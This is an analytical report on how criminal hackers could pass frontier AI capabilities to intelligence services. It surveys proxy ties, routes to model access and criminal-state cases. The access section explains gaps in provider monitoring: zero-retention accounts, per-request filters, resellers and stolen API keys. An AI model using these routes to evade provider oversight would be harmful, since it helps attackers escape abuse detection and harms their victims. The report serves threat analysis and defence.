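# How Criminal Hackers Could Pass Frontier AI Capabilities to State Intelligence Services

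## The actors, the routes and the question of who benefits

A cyber proxy is a hacker, criminal group or company outside government whose operations serve a state, which may direct them closely, loosely or not at all. The earliest case in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Cybercrime* (2025) dates from 1986, when the KGB, the Soviet security service, employed a hacker named Markus Hess to steal data from military and industrial computers in the United States, Europe and East Asia. States still use proxies for much the same reasons. Criminals cost less than trained staff, and a government can deny any involvement with them.

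Frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time, may now add to what a criminal hacker can offer an intelligence service. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which develop the leading ones, mostly keep them on their own computers or those of a partner cloud company. Customers send a request (a prompt) and get text or actions back. The company supplying the model (the provider) can therefore refuse customers, watch for abuse and close accounts. Nobody can control access to an open-weight model in this way, because anyone can download and run it.

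An intelligence service that a provider would refuse as a customer might still benefit from a criminal's account. The nominal user is the person or organisation named on the account, and the beneficiary is whoever finally gains from its output. The provider has a contract with the nominal user. Whether it can identify the beneficiary depends a good deal on how criminals and states deal with each other and how the criminal got access to the model.

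### The criminal market and its customers

Criminals who break into computers for money rarely do the whole job themselves. Ransomware groups are an example. Their software encrypts a victim's files so that they can demand payment for unlocking them and, increasingly, for not publishing copies. Europol, the EU police agency, counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025 (*The evolving threat landscape. How encryption, proxies and AI are expanding cybercrime*, 2026). The people behind a brand often run it as a platform and sign up affiliates, who carry out the attacks and hand over a share of each ransom. At Qilin, a dominant brand that year, affiliates kept 80 to 85 per cent.

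Affiliates have their own suppliers. Initial access brokers sell access to networks that have already been breached, often with passwords collected by infostealers (programs that harvest saved logins). "Bulletproof" hosting firms rent out servers and ignore takedown requests. Mixing services pool many people's cryptocurrency so that investigators lose track of whose money is whose. Cryptomixer, which Swiss and German police shut down in November 2025, had mixed more than €1.3 billion in Bitcoin since 2016.

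Criminals who sell hacking tools and services have little reason to ask who is buying. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes state hackers as one more buyer of malware, stolen logins and hosting, and Europol came to the same view a year later. Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, has used malware from criminal markets and servers from a seller who advertises as "yalishanda". Buying from criminals saves states money and helps their operations blend in with ordinary crime.

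Contractors, the private firms and individuals who sell hacking, surveillance or analysis to governments, have closer ties to the state than criminals do, though some are also involved in crime. Google judges that APT41, a Chinese group, is most likely a contractor for the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The group has also long stolen from video-game companies.

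### Toleration, tasking and co-option

*Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* (Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash, 2026) sorts Russia's proxies by their ties to the state, from groups that intelligence officers commission to hosting companies that knowingly serve malicious clients.

Toleration means that a state knowingly leaves criminals alone, usually on unwritten conditions such as sparing targets at home. The LockBit 5.0 ransomware, for instance, checks a machine's location to avoid infecting Russian-language systems, as one would expect from criminals keeping such a bargain.

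In tasking, an official asks or pays a criminal or contractor for a particular target, tool or set of data. In an indictment, US prosecutors accused two officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, of directing and paying criminals who stole data from millions of Yahoo email accounts.

In co-option, a state draws a criminal into lasting service through recruitment, pressure or protection from prosecution. The RomCom group may be an example. It has committed financial crime since at least 2019, and in late 2022 it added espionage that Google judges to serve Russian interests. Google's analysts do not know exactly what ties the group to the Russian state.

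That uncertainty is normal. Hakmeh and colleagues warn that open sources often show that a group's actions match a state's aims, but not that any official ordered them. Europol adds that some criminals serve as proxies without knowing it. A simple purchase requires none of the three ties.

### Ways to reach a model

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone from people using the company's own app to customers of other firms that have built Anthropic's model, Claude, into their products. Anthropic learns much more about some of these users than about others.

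A provider learns most about subscribers who use its app, because it has both their sign-up details and their conversations. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company routinely keeps prompts and answers from its consumer plans.

Software accesses a model with an API key, a secret string sent with each request so the provider knows whom to bill. One key may serve a single programmer or a firm with a hundred thousand customers. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* suggests that developers give each user an ID and, if they choose to pass it on, hash it first, scrambling it so that Anthropic cannot read a name from it. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* describes much the same scheme. These IDs help an honest developer find a bad customer but do little when the key holder is the one misusing the model.

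Some business customers also have a zero data retention agreement. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, the company does not keep prompts or answers after processing a request, and its staff cannot review them. The older safety systems that fit this arrangement check each request separately, so they can miss some serious misuse that, as both OpenAI and Anthropic accept, shows only across many requests. Anthropic gives state espionage and data extortion as examples. Since June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept 30 days of traffic for its strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. OpenAI has previewed a system that looks for patterns across requests without letting staff read them.

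Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible companies can still use the Fable models without retention for a limited time, with the real-time filters running. Under the planned replacement, which Anthropic announced in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the logs can stay in the customer's own cloud storage and alerts go to the customer's own staff. If someone stole a bank's key, the bank would probably find out quickly this way. The arrangement would work badly if the customer were itself a front, although the large banks and payment companies that Anthropic consulted are unlikely to be.

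Customers can also rent the same models from a cloud company, which then holds the evidence. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon's cloud division stores all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, may have its staff review traffic its filters flag, and does not share the stored text with the model's developer. A customer who uses Claude both directly and through Amazon would leave part of the evidence with each company.

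The least visible users are those who go through a reseller, an intermediary that sells access through accounts it holds, pools or has obtained by fraud. Providers authorise some resellers. The unauthorised ones that serve China are often called transfer stations, which Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes as proxies that sit between Chinese users and Anthropic's systems and hide where the queries come from. The newsletter ChinaTalk found them trading quite openly, at far below the official price. Their customers are largely students, academics, developers and hobbyists, so a spy among them would be hard to pick out, and the provider would see only the reseller's accounts.

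When criminals use a stolen AI key, the user on record is a victim who doesn't know it is happening. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes criminals, whom the company suspects of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters, using one victim's key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

### Four routes to a state

Given these actors and these ways in, a model's abilities could reach an intelligence service by four routes:

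1. Resold access. The service's own operators use the model, through an account that a reseller or a criminal supplies.
2. Commissioned work. An official orders a particular result, and the criminal produces it with the model's help.
3. Stolen data. The criminal uses the model to steal for his own profit, and the service then buys the data, demands it or downloads it from the site where he published it.
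4. Tools and flaws. The criminal or contractor uses the model to write malware or find weaknesses in software, and sells the result to the state.

Resold access is the only route that lets the intelligence service use the model itself. The other routes give it a finished product, so it is limited to what the criminal can make, but its own people never access the account.

Most of these routes existed before AI. The Yahoo case was commissioned work, if the indictment is right. For stolen data, Google's analysts reported that hackers of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into European organisations in 2021 with logins that probably came from a criminal's infostealer campaign. For tools and flaws, a parallel is UNC5174, a Chinese access broker and possible contractor, which in 2024 exploited newly announced software flaws that several other China-linked groups were also found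 using. The closest parallel to resold access is the renting of criminal servers. None of these cases involved a frontier model, so it is an inference, though a plausible one, that the same dealings would work if the criminal had one. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, notes that Anthropic's 2026 report includes an "exploit foundry" run by Chinese undergraduates. Such a group could supply exploits to a state buyer, whether or not this one did.

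### One account, four beneficiaries

Suppose a ransomware affiliate holds an API account in the name of a small IT-support firm. He uses a frontier model much as a real support firm might, to explain unfamiliar network settings, write scripts and sort many documents. The provider has the firm's name, payment details, the IP addresses he connects from and, unless he has a zero-retention agreement, his recent prompts.

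At first he works for himself. He breaks into an engineering company, has the model sort its files, and publishes them when the company refuses to pay. An intelligence service then downloads the drawings it wants. He never learns of this, and in the provider's records he appears to be an IT firm going through an engineering company's documents.

A few months later, an official who knows about the hacker's work asks him for a particular manufacturer's email. The hacker works the same way as before. The record again looks like an IT firm going through an engineering company's documents. The only clue is the company's name, which would mean something only to a reviewer who knows that it makes parts for military drones.

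When business is slow, the hacker uses the model to find a vulnerability in widely used office software and sells it to a broker whose client is a government ministry. Security staff around the world ask models similar questions for legitimate reasons. Finally, he rents out spare capacity on his access key, and one of his customers is an intelligence officer who uses it to sort stolen mail.

The four records may differ. The tenant would leave the most evidence, since a second person brings his own language, working hours and interests, and a careful investigator might notice the change. The published drawings would show no such change, because the state gets involved only after the last prompt. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says the company's investigators will attribute an operation to someone only where the evidence allows it, and the 2026 misuse report says an attacker's sophistication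 is no longer a reliable guide to who is responsible.

However, a provider does not always need to know who benefits. If it catches the affiliate committing extortion and bans him, it closes all four routes through that account. The beneficiary's identity matters more when the activity itself looks innocent, such as searching for software flaws. It also matters when deciding which cases to investigate first and which to take to a government.

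### The links that must all hold

A state can benefit only if the criminal first gains access to a model capable enough to matter. In the cases Anthropic described in September 2026, attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos classes except in one case of illicit distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

The model must then give the criminal real uplift, meaning that he achieves more with it than he would have without it. Anthropic judges this by speed, scale and depth. The bar is higher for a state service, which may already have capable staff, open-weight models and its own accounts. Anthropic's report describes an operation consistent with Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the SVR's hackers, that used Claude against more than 20 organisations, apparently without a criminal intermediary. A criminal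 proxy is useful to such a service only if it provides something the service cannot get as easily itself or does not want to be caught getting.

The state must also be able to obtain the product, either through a tie to the criminal or in a market where both do business, and must have someone who can use it. And the provider must fail to notice or stop the activity in time. A ban that comes after the files have left the victim's network protects the next victim, but the intelligence service keeps what it has already obtained.

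The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its four links, each given that the earlier links hold. If each of these were one half, the chain would hold one time in sixteen. Strengthening one link can also weaken another, because a criminal who relies more on the model is likely to get more uplift but leaves more evidence in the provider's logs. The following sections test each link in turn, starting with whether states take what criminals offer, where the evidence is oldest.

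## Court cases, sanctions and leaked files on criminals who worked for states

Prosecutors, sanctions offices and leakers have published a good deal about criminals who worked for intelligence services, including the price of a single mailbox in two cases. Some of these documents are more reliable than others. A guilty plea is an admission in court. An indictment contains what prosecutors expect to prove, and a US grand jury can approve one on probable cause, a much lower standard than a conviction requires. Governments impose sanctions by administrative decision, often based on intelligence they never publish. Leaked chats and contracts are candid because nobody wrote them for a court, but colleagues boast to each other, and the leaker decides what to release.

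### The Yahoo intrusion

The Yahoo case is the most fully documented. In 2017 a grand jury in California indicted two FSB officers, Dmitry Dokuchaev and Igor Sushchin, and two hackers, Alexsey Belan and Karim Baratov. The officers had made very different deals with each hacker.

US grand juries had already indicted Belan twice for breaking into e-commerce companies. Police in a European country arrested him in June 2013, but he escaped to Russia before they could extradite him. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian FSB Officers And Their Criminal Conspirators For Hacking Yahoo*, Interpol had asked its members, including Russia, to detain him. Dokuchaev worked in the FSB unit that handles cybercrime questions from the FBI. The Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America v. Dmitry Dokuchaev*, alleges that Dokuchaev and Sushchin used Belan instead of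 arresting him.

Belan got into Yahoo's network in early 2014. Late that year he copied at least part of its user database, which held account details, but not messages, for more than 500 million accounts. When someone logs in to webmail, the site stores a small file called a cookie in the browser so that the person doesn't have to type the password again. The stolen database contained a secret value for each account, which the conspirators could use to forge cookies and open mailboxes without a password. They read more than 6,500 mailboxes this way. The forged cookies failed if the owner had changed the password after the theft, which helped prosecutors tie the break-ins to Belan's copy.

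The officers did much of the reading themselves. Dokuchaev forged cookies, and in July 2015 he sent his superior, Sushchin, a cookie for one account with instructions for using it. Belan had therefore given the service a way in that its own officers could use. No other case from before AI comes so close to resold access.

His reward was mostly protection. He stayed free, and in July 2016 Dokuchaev sent him information on FSB investigations and on how the service uses informants to catch hackers. He also kept whatever he could make on the side from Yahoo. He searched mailboxes for gift cards and credit card numbers, redirected people looking for erectile dysfunction drugs to a pharmacy that paid him commission, and forged cookies for more than 30 million accounts to collect addresses for spam. The pharmacy scheme ran in November 2014, around the time he was giving the officers access to Yahoo's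 network.

Baratov, who lived in Canada, worked for money. When the officers wanted access to a mailbox at Google or another provider, Dokuchaev hired him to get it. Baratov tricked the owner into giving up the password, sent Dokuchaev proof of access, and handed over the password after he was paid about $100. He took on at least 80 accounts, and would have earned only about $8,000 for getting into all 80.

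A court has settled only Baratov's part in the case. He pleaded guilty in November 2017, and a judge gave him five years, according to the US Department of Justice's *International Hacker-For-Hire Who Conspired With And Aided Russian FSB Officers Sentenced*. He admitted to hacking more than 11,000 mailboxes since about 2010, so the officer's orders made up less than 1% of his jobs. The department also said he advertised on a network of mostly Russian-language hacker-for-hire pages. Prosecutors said he did not know he was working for a spy agency. If Baratov had held an account with an AI provider, the provider could have checked his passport and asked who his clients were, and he could have answered honestly without mentioning the FSB.

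It is unclear even whether the officers were serving the FSB, a faction inside it or themselves. Many targets were ones the FSB would be expected to choose, such as Russian journalists, officials from neighbouring countries and US government staff. But Sushchin was also working undercover as head of information security at a Russian investment bank, and he ordered break-ins against one of its board members, the man's wife and his secretary. Baratov's targets included an officer in the Russian interior ministry's own cybercrime department. emptywheel, a US blog on national security and law, notes that Russia charged Dokuchaev with treason in December 2016, and argues that he seems to have tried harder to hide this work from Russian authorities than from American ones.

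### Evil Corp

Evil Corp was a Moscow crime group that Maksim Yakubets ran with his father, brother and cousins. Its Dridex malware stole banking logins, and it later moved into ransomware. *Treasury Sanctions Evil Corp, the Russia-Based Cybercriminal Group Behind Dridex Malware* (US FinCEN, 2019) put its thefts at more than $100 million, and *Evil Corp* (UK National Crime Agency, 2024) estimated that it had extorted $300 million.

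Both governments have accused the group of working for Russian intelligence. Kharon's *Russian ‘Evil Corp’ Sanctioned by U.S., Two Members Charged* summarises the Treasury's 2019 position that Yakubets was working for the FSB as of 2017 and by April 2018 was applying to it for a licence to handle classified information. According to the US statement quoted in RFE/RL's *U.S. Sanctions, Indicts Hackers With Alleged Russian Intelligence Ties*, his projects for the state included obtaining confidential documents by hacking. In 2024 the National Crime Agency reported that Russian intelligence services had tasked Evil Corp before 2019 with attacks and espionage against NATO allies, and that Yakubets had built or tried to build contacts in the FSB, the SVR and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

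Neither government has named a target, released a supporting document or identified a payment. The criminal charges against Yakubets are for hacking and bank fraud, so a trial might not test the espionage claims. The British agency drew on police intelligence, private firms, open sources and an assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and outside readers cannot tell which of these supports the sentence about NATO.

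The evidence of protection is much stronger. Yakubets's father-in-law, Eduard Benderskiy, a former senior officer of the secretive FSB unit Vympel, used his contacts to introduce the group to intelligence officials. After the United States indicted and sanctioned the group's leaders in December 2019, he arranged security for senior members and made sure the Russian authorities left them alone. The British sanctions listing, reproduced by the Government of Jersey (2024), describes his help as both political and physical protection.

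An official who can offer criminals protection has less need to pay them in cash. A group with hundreds of millions of dollars has little need for $100 per mailbox, but it needs someone to keep the police away and would find it hard to refuse that person a favour. This would presumably also be true if the favour were a week's work with a frontier model, though nothing in the Evil Corp record involves such a model.

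Exposure did do the group some harm. It gave up Dridex, went through a string of new ransomware names and, according to the agency, became paranoid. Yakubets's deputy, Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, became an affiliate of LockBit, then a rival brand. Igor Turashev, who had split from Yakubets, entered a hackathon run by the Wagner mercenary group in December 2022, and his company came third.

### DanaBot's second version

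The administrators of DanaBot, a program for stealing passwords and banking details, rented it to other criminals. The cybercrime news site Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the FBI identified at least 40 customers paying $3,000 to $4,000 a month. By the time US prosecutors unsealed charges against 16 people in May 2025, DanaBot had infected more than 300,000 computers and caused at least $50 million in damage, according to the US Department of Justice's *16 Defendants Federally Charged in Connection with DanaBot Malware Scheme*.

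Prosecutors allege that the administrators also ran a version for spying, on separate servers from the criminal version. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment USA v. Aleksandr Stepanov Danil Khalitov et al* traces the espionage version's data to storage in Russia. This version recorded everything a victim did on the computer, a function that ordinary customers had to switch on by hand. It targeted military, diplomatic, government and non-governmental organisations. The stolen material included diplomats' financial transactions, their day-to-day correspondence and summaries of one country's dealings with the United States.

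The record contains less about who requested the thefts. The grand jury attributed them to "unindicted co-conspirators". Uren (2025), in *Russia's Cybercriminals and Spies Are Officially in Cahoots*, interprets the case as a formal arrangement in which DanaBot's administrators did ongoing work to meet state requirements, but accepts that the indictment does not explain how they dealt with the intelligence services. *US DoJ takedown shows Russian eCrime actors co-opted for state espionage* (GovTech Review, 2025) reports that CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped the investigators, ties two of the many separate DanaBot networks to Russian intelligence. Nobody has published a price for the work. The administrators continued to rent out DanaBot throughout.

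Krebs on Security notes that the espionage version reached computers in Belarus and Russia. Russian criminals normally avoid targets at home, so spying there suggests that somebody with authority had allowed it, although a criminal's poor judgement would also explain it.

The indictment dates the espionage version to January 2021, but *The Hidden Threat* (Eckel, 2025) cites researchers who found DanaBot in espionage campaigns in October 2019 and January 2020. Some emails in those campaigns posed as reports from the international monitors in eastern Ukraine. The spies may have started with the ordinary version and later got their own.

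Eckel also asked a former Russian hacker about the arrangement. The hacker thought it normal for a successful criminal to keep the state happy, perhaps by approaching "a friend of a friend", and so gain protection, known in Russian slang as a *krysha*, or roof. If he is right, there may have been no request, because criminals who want protection can volunteer. A criminal who could do something impressive with a strong AI model would have a reason to tell officials.

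DanaBot had a forerunner in ZeuS, a program used in many online bank thefts. Its author built a custom version that searched infected computers in Ukraine for words likely to appear only in classified documents. A criminal tool already installed on thousands of machines needs little change to gather intelligence, because it has already gained access, which is the hard part.

### i-Soon's price list

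i-Soon, a Shanghai company whose Chinese name is Anxun, was a contractor and sold hacking openly to Chinese government clients. In February 2024 an unknown person posted several hundred of its internal files online, including contracts, sales brochures and staff chats. Two employees confirmed to reporters that the leak was real. In March 2025 US prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two officers of the Ministry of Public Security, China's national police. None of them has stood trial.

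Prosecutors allege that i-Soon charged roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, at least a hundred times what Baratov got. The comparison is rough because Baratov sold passwords to private webmail accounts, while i-Soon had offices and staff to pay for and sold to government departments. The leaked files show that official clients could also be stingy. Data from Vietnam's economy ministry brought in about $55,000, and i-Soon's employees complained to each other about their wages.

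i-Soon sold in two ways. Sometimes the Ministry of State Security or the police ordered a particular intrusion, including against Chinese dissidents abroad. At other times i-Soon broke in on its own initiative and then tried to sell what it had found, and prosecutors counted at least 43 separate bureaus of the two ministries among the customers for such data. It also taught police officers to hack for themselves and sold them tools.

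One firm's activities covered every route by which a criminal's AI use might reach a state, except resold access. In its speculative thefts, the state became involved only after the intrusion, as it did with the drawings the ransomware affiliate published, and the firm may not have known which bureau would buy what it stole.

Freelancers sold stolen data too. On the same day, prosecutors unsealed charges against Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, who they say hacked for profit over many years. Zhou allegedly brokered data that Yin had stolen, selling some of it through i-Soon. Prosecutors say only some of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government or military.

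### What Conti and TrickBot members told each other

The best inside view of a ransomware group comes from Conti's internal messages. Somebody leaked tens of thousands of them in February 2022, days after the group declared full support for the Russian government over the invasion of Ukraine. Further leaks covered TrickBot, a closely related malware group with many of the same people.

The members wrote quite often about the security services, though usually at second hand. In 2020 a senior manager known as Stern mentioned opening an office for "government topics". Another member, Professor, wrote that people outside the group wanted material on Covid-19, and that "cozy bears", a reference to the SVR's hackers, were already working through the targets. In April 2021 members discussed getting into the files of a contributor to Bellingcat, an investigative group that had exposed the FSB's part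 in poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. One asked whether they were patriots, and another replied that of course they were.

Other sources support some of this. Bellingcat's Christo Grozev said he had earlier received a tip about criminals hacking a contributor on FSB orders. British and US officials said that Vitaly Kovalev, a senior TrickBot figure whom they sanctioned in 2023, had a relationship with Russian intelligence. German police identified him as Stern in 2025. The US Treasury was more careful about the group as a whole, saying that TrickBot's preparations in 2020 had aligned it with Russian state objectives but not that anyone gave an order.

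Much of the rest could be rumour. No message in the chats records an officer's instruction, a payment and a delivery together, as the Yahoo indictment does. A manager who hints at friends in the security services gains standing with his staff and reassures them that they won't go to prison, whether or not the friends exist. Conti backed away from its declaration of loyalty within hours, saying that it was allied with no government. It could have done so to hide ties to the state, or only because it employed Ukrainians.

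In the leaked files, Google Threat Intelligence Group found instructions telling Conti members to pull confidential documents, staff records and files on company projects out of stolen data for use in ransom negotiations. A spy would want many of the same files. Conti's members had to sort the data by hand, but a language model does this work well.

### A sale of exploits and an Iranian sideline

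Peter Williams, an Australian, managed a unit of the US defence company L3Harris that developed exploits, code that takes advantage of software flaws, for the US government and its close allies. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight components over three years and selling them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer. He signed contracts that promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency, with extra payments for support after the sale, and received about $1.3 million. His employer put its loss at $35 million. In February 2026 a US judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison, and the Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero.

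Williams knew where his goods might end up, but he dealt only with a company that acted as a broker. The public record does not show which Russian agency, if any, used the components after they reached the broker. Someone could sell an exploit found with a model's help through a broker in the same way.

In an Iranian case, hackers working for the state supplied criminals. In August 2024 the FBI and two other US agencies described a group, often called Fox Kitten or Pioneer Kitten, that stole sensitive data for the Iranian government, including from Israel and Azerbaijan. The group also sold ransomware affiliates access to American schools, hospitals and companies, and helped them lock the victims' systems for a share of the ransom. The hackers were vague with these partners about their nationality. The FBI judged that the Iranian government had probably not approved the ransomware work, partly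 because the hackers worried about the government watching their cryptocurrency.

So state hackers and ransomware crews worked together, but probably for the state hackers' private gain. An investigator who found both groups in one network and assumed that the state was in charge would have been wrong.

### Toleration, tasking or co-option

| Case | Closest tie | What the criminal or seller got | Standing of the evidence |
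|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo: Baratov | Tasking | About $100 per mailbox | Guilty plea |
| Yahoo: Belan | Co-option | Freedom from arrest, tips on investigations | Untried indictment |
| Evil Corp | Co-option | Protection through Benderskiy | Sanctions, agency report |
| DanaBot | Probably tasking | Unknown | Untried indictment |
| i-Soon | Tasking, plus speculative sales | $10,000 to $75,000 per inbox | Leaked files, untried indictment |
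| Conti and TrickBot | Toleration, with some claimed tasking | Hints of protection | Members' chats, sanctions |
| Williams | None: a sale through a broker | About $1.3 million | Guilty plea |
| Fox Kitten | None of the three: state hackers serving criminals | A share of ransoms | FBI assessment |

The table lists some cases under one category although they fit two. Belan was tolerated before anyone gave him tasks, and the tasks grew into a lasting arrangement. Hakmeh and colleagues likewise say that Russian proxy groups in general can change category from one operation to the next, or fit several at once.

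Tasking is the easiest tie to document, because it produces orders, deliveries and sometimes payments. In 2024 the US Department of Justice charged five officers of the GRU's Unit 29155 and a civilian it had already indicted for hacking. Google's analysts believe he was probably a criminal contractor and that he managed the computers the unit used to launch destructive software against Ukraine in January 2022. The indictment alleges a single conspiracy between him and the officers, a much more direct tie than most cases show.

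Recruitment leaves fewer traces. The US Treasury has alleged that the FSB and the GRU used conventions run by Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, as recruiting events. The company rejected the accusations. Conversations at such events are rarely written down, and a person who accepts an offer may look no different to outsiders.

Toleration is even harder to prove, because the evidence for it is a state's failure to act. CrowdStrike notes that Russia could easily have investigated DanaBot's operators and that no public evidence shows it did. But Russian police do sometimes act, as when they arrested members of the REvil ransomware group in January 2022. Prosecutors everywhere also ignore many criminals because they lack time, interest or foreign cooperation. The case for toleration is strongest when a state received a specific request to act against a criminal and did the opposite,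 as with Belan.

### What the documents leave out

All these cases became public because somebody's secrecy failed. Baratov lived in a country that would arrest him. DanaBot's developers infected their own computers, sometimes by accident, and their stolen passwords ended up on servers that the FBI seized. Insiders or intruders leaked the files of i-Soon and Conti. An intelligence service would most like to have a careful criminal who lives in Russia, has loyal colleagues and deals with one officer in person, and such a criminal would probably appear in none of these records.

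No one can therefore work out from the cases how common such ties are. Suppose that six of 120 ransomware groups had documented links to a state. That could mean that 12 groups work for states and half of those ties have come to light, or that 60 groups do and only one tie in ten has. Hakmeh and colleagues expect that the public record captures only a fraction of proxy activity, but nobody knows how large that fraction is.

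The Russian cases are also less independent than they look, because three of the best-known involve men from one circle of acquaintances. Yakubets had worked since at least 2009 with Kovalev of TrickBot and with Evgeniy Bogachev, whom the US sanctioned over ZeuS. He and Kovalev later belonged to the same crime group, the Business Club. These cases may show how Russian intelligence deals with cybercriminals in general, or only how it dealt with a few wealthy and well-connected men.

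The governments that publish these documents also choose what to include. American and British officials have more reason to publicise misconduct by Russia, China and Iran than to describe how friendly services use hackers. They also omit details to protect their sources, which may be why the British paper names no NATO target. Such omissions can make a well-founded claim look weak, and outsiders cannot distinguish it from a claim that is weak.

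The delay between a crime and public charges may matter most for AI. The Yahoo conspiracy began by January 2014, and the charges came in 2017. Prosecutors obtained the DanaBot indictment in September 2022 but kept it sealed until May 2025, more than four years after the alleged espionage version appeared. If a criminal used a frontier model on an intelligence officer's orders in 2026, a similar delay would mean that charges became public between 2029 and 2031. The lack of public charges today is therefore weak evidence that no criminal has done this.

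## Technical observation of states using criminal tools and services

Security firms often publish what they find in a victim's network within months, long before prosecutors unseal anything. They can also detect a state using criminals' tools, which court records rarely cover because the state can do so without giving anyone an order.

### How responders work out who was there

Victims call in incident responders after a break-in, while network defenders continuously monitor customers' computers through security software. Both see the malware an intruder ran, the servers it contacted, the logins the intruder used and the time of each step. They group intrusions that share such traces into a cluster and give it a number or a name. Each firm picks its own names, so the group Microsoft calls Secret Blizzard is roughly the one Google calls Turla.

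To link a cluster of activity to a state, analysts look for things that ordinary criminals would be unlikely to have or want. Malware that only one group has ever used is good evidence, and so is a server used in an operation that a government has already attributed to that state. Targets also help, since few criminals would profit from hacking drone pilots' laptops. If a state group buys its malware and rents its servers, its choice of targets may be the only clue, at least until it installs its own tools.

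Investigators often can't tell whether a criminal sold intruders their access, because the logs of the first break-in no longer exist. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), intruders using Brickstorm, a backdoor program that gives hidden access, stayed in networks for an average of 393 days. Organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days.

Where logs survive, timing can help show whether a state had a deal with a criminal group. In 2022, a group that had broken into a network typically took more than eight hours to pass its access to a second group. In 2025 the median was 22 seconds. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, believes that the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in, which means that the two have agreed on it beforehand. State malware that arrived seconds after a criminal's would be much better evidence of a deal than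 state malware that arrived six months later.

### Google's 2025 study

Google Threat Intelligence Group based its February 2025 study on Mandiant's cases and its own tracking of hacking groups. In 2024 Mandiant's consultants handled almost four times as many intrusions by financially motivated groups as by state-backed ones. The gap was much wider at Managed Defense, a Mandiant service that monitors customers' networks.

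Other sources use different measures. Mandiant's 2026 report counts clusters instead of intrusions. Strazdina (2025), in *Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2025*, gives shares of the attacks whose motive Microsoft knew. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) gives the period those shares cover.

| What the firm counted | Period | Financial motive | Espionage |
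|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant incident response: intrusions | 2024 | 55% | 15% |
| Mandiant Managed Defense: intrusions | 2024 | 67% | 4.5% |
| Mandiant: threat clusters | 2024 | 55% | 8% |
| Mandiant: threat clusters | 2025 | 41% | 16% |
| Microsoft: attacks with a known motive | July 2024 to June 2025 | 52% (extortion and ransomware) | 4% |

Criminals outnumber spies in every row, by ratios from under 3:1 to about 15:1. Some of the variation probably comes from differences in who the customers are and how intrusions are detected. Ransomware crews announce themselves, while the spies in Mandiant's 2025 cases went unnoticed for a median of 122 days, so any year's count misses spies who haven't been found yet.

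None of these figures measures how often spies use criminal tools, and they may even obscure it. If spies broke in with malware bought on a forum and defenders removed them before they did anything unusual, the firm would probably record the intrusion as criminal.

Analysts have identified Russia drawing on criminal forums more often than any other state. Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, groups that Google suspects of belonging to Russian military intelligence have favoured cheap, disposable tools. If defenders expose a bought program, the agency doesn't have to pay to develop a replacement. Sandworm used Rhadamanthys, a criminal infostealer, against victims in Ukraine and Poland in 2022 and 2023. In one campaign it targeted a Ukrainian drone manufacturer and delivered the infostealer with SmokeLoader, a program popular on a Russian-language forum.

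A suspected Iranian group also used Rhadamanthys, in a May 2024 operation with Israeli nuclear research as bait. The Russians and Iranians are much more likely to have bought from the same market than to have worked together. Likewise, a state group and a ransomware gang that share a tool are not necessarily working together.

The Chinese examples are more mixed. APT41 stole digital certificates, which show where software comes from, and other Chinese espionage groups then used them. Another Chinese espionage group, UNC2286, deployed ransomware with a ransom note largely copied from DarkSide, a well-known criminal brand. Google's analysts found no other link to DarkSide and think the extortion may have been a cover for spying.

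In North Korea, the same people often both spy and steal for the state. A UN report put the country's cryptocurrency thefts between 2017 and 2023 at about $3 billion. APT43, a North Korean espionage group, uses stolen cryptocurrency to pay for its own servers. An intelligence service that steals its own funds has less need of criminal partners, although it still needs people to launder the money.

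Google Threat Intelligence Group said it had no independent evidence that Fox Kitten, the Iranian group, had worked with ransomware affiliates. It also could not confirm the most detailed public account of a state taking advantage of criminals' access, Microsoft's report that Russian spies had used a criminal botnet.

### Secret Blizzard and the Amadey bots

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency attributes Secret Blizzard to Center 16 of the FSB. Amadey is criminal malware that turns computers into remotely controlled bots, and criminals can rent it as a service. The criminals Microsoft tracks as Storm-1919 mostly use Amadey to mine cryptocurrency on victims' computers.

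In December 2024 Microsoft described what happened on devices linked to the Ukrainian military that March and April:

1. Amadey infected many computers around the world, some of them belonging to Ukrainian soldiers.
2. Secret Blizzard used the bots to place a small script on machines it had selected. The script carried a copy of Amadey and also contacted a server that Secret Blizzard controlled.
3. On machines that looked promising, the group ran a survey tool that listed files, network settings and active users. One sign of a promising machine was a connection through Starlink, the satellite internet service common among Ukrainian front-line units.
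4. If the survey showed that a machine was worth keeping, the group installed its own backdoor, Tavdig, and then a second one, KazuarV2, for longer-term spying.

Microsoft recognised Secret Blizzard mainly by the group's own tools, Tavdig and KazuarV2. Until the third step, the machines would have looked like any others infected with a cryptocurrency miner. Microsoft's antivirus was off on several of them during the first infection, so the company saw the group's programs only weeks or months later.

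Microsoft does not know how Secret Blizzard gained access to the bots. The group may have paid for access or secretly broken into the criminals' Amadey control panels. The script used a separate server, which suggests that the group did not directly control Amadey's own servers, but this could be true whether it bought access or broke in.

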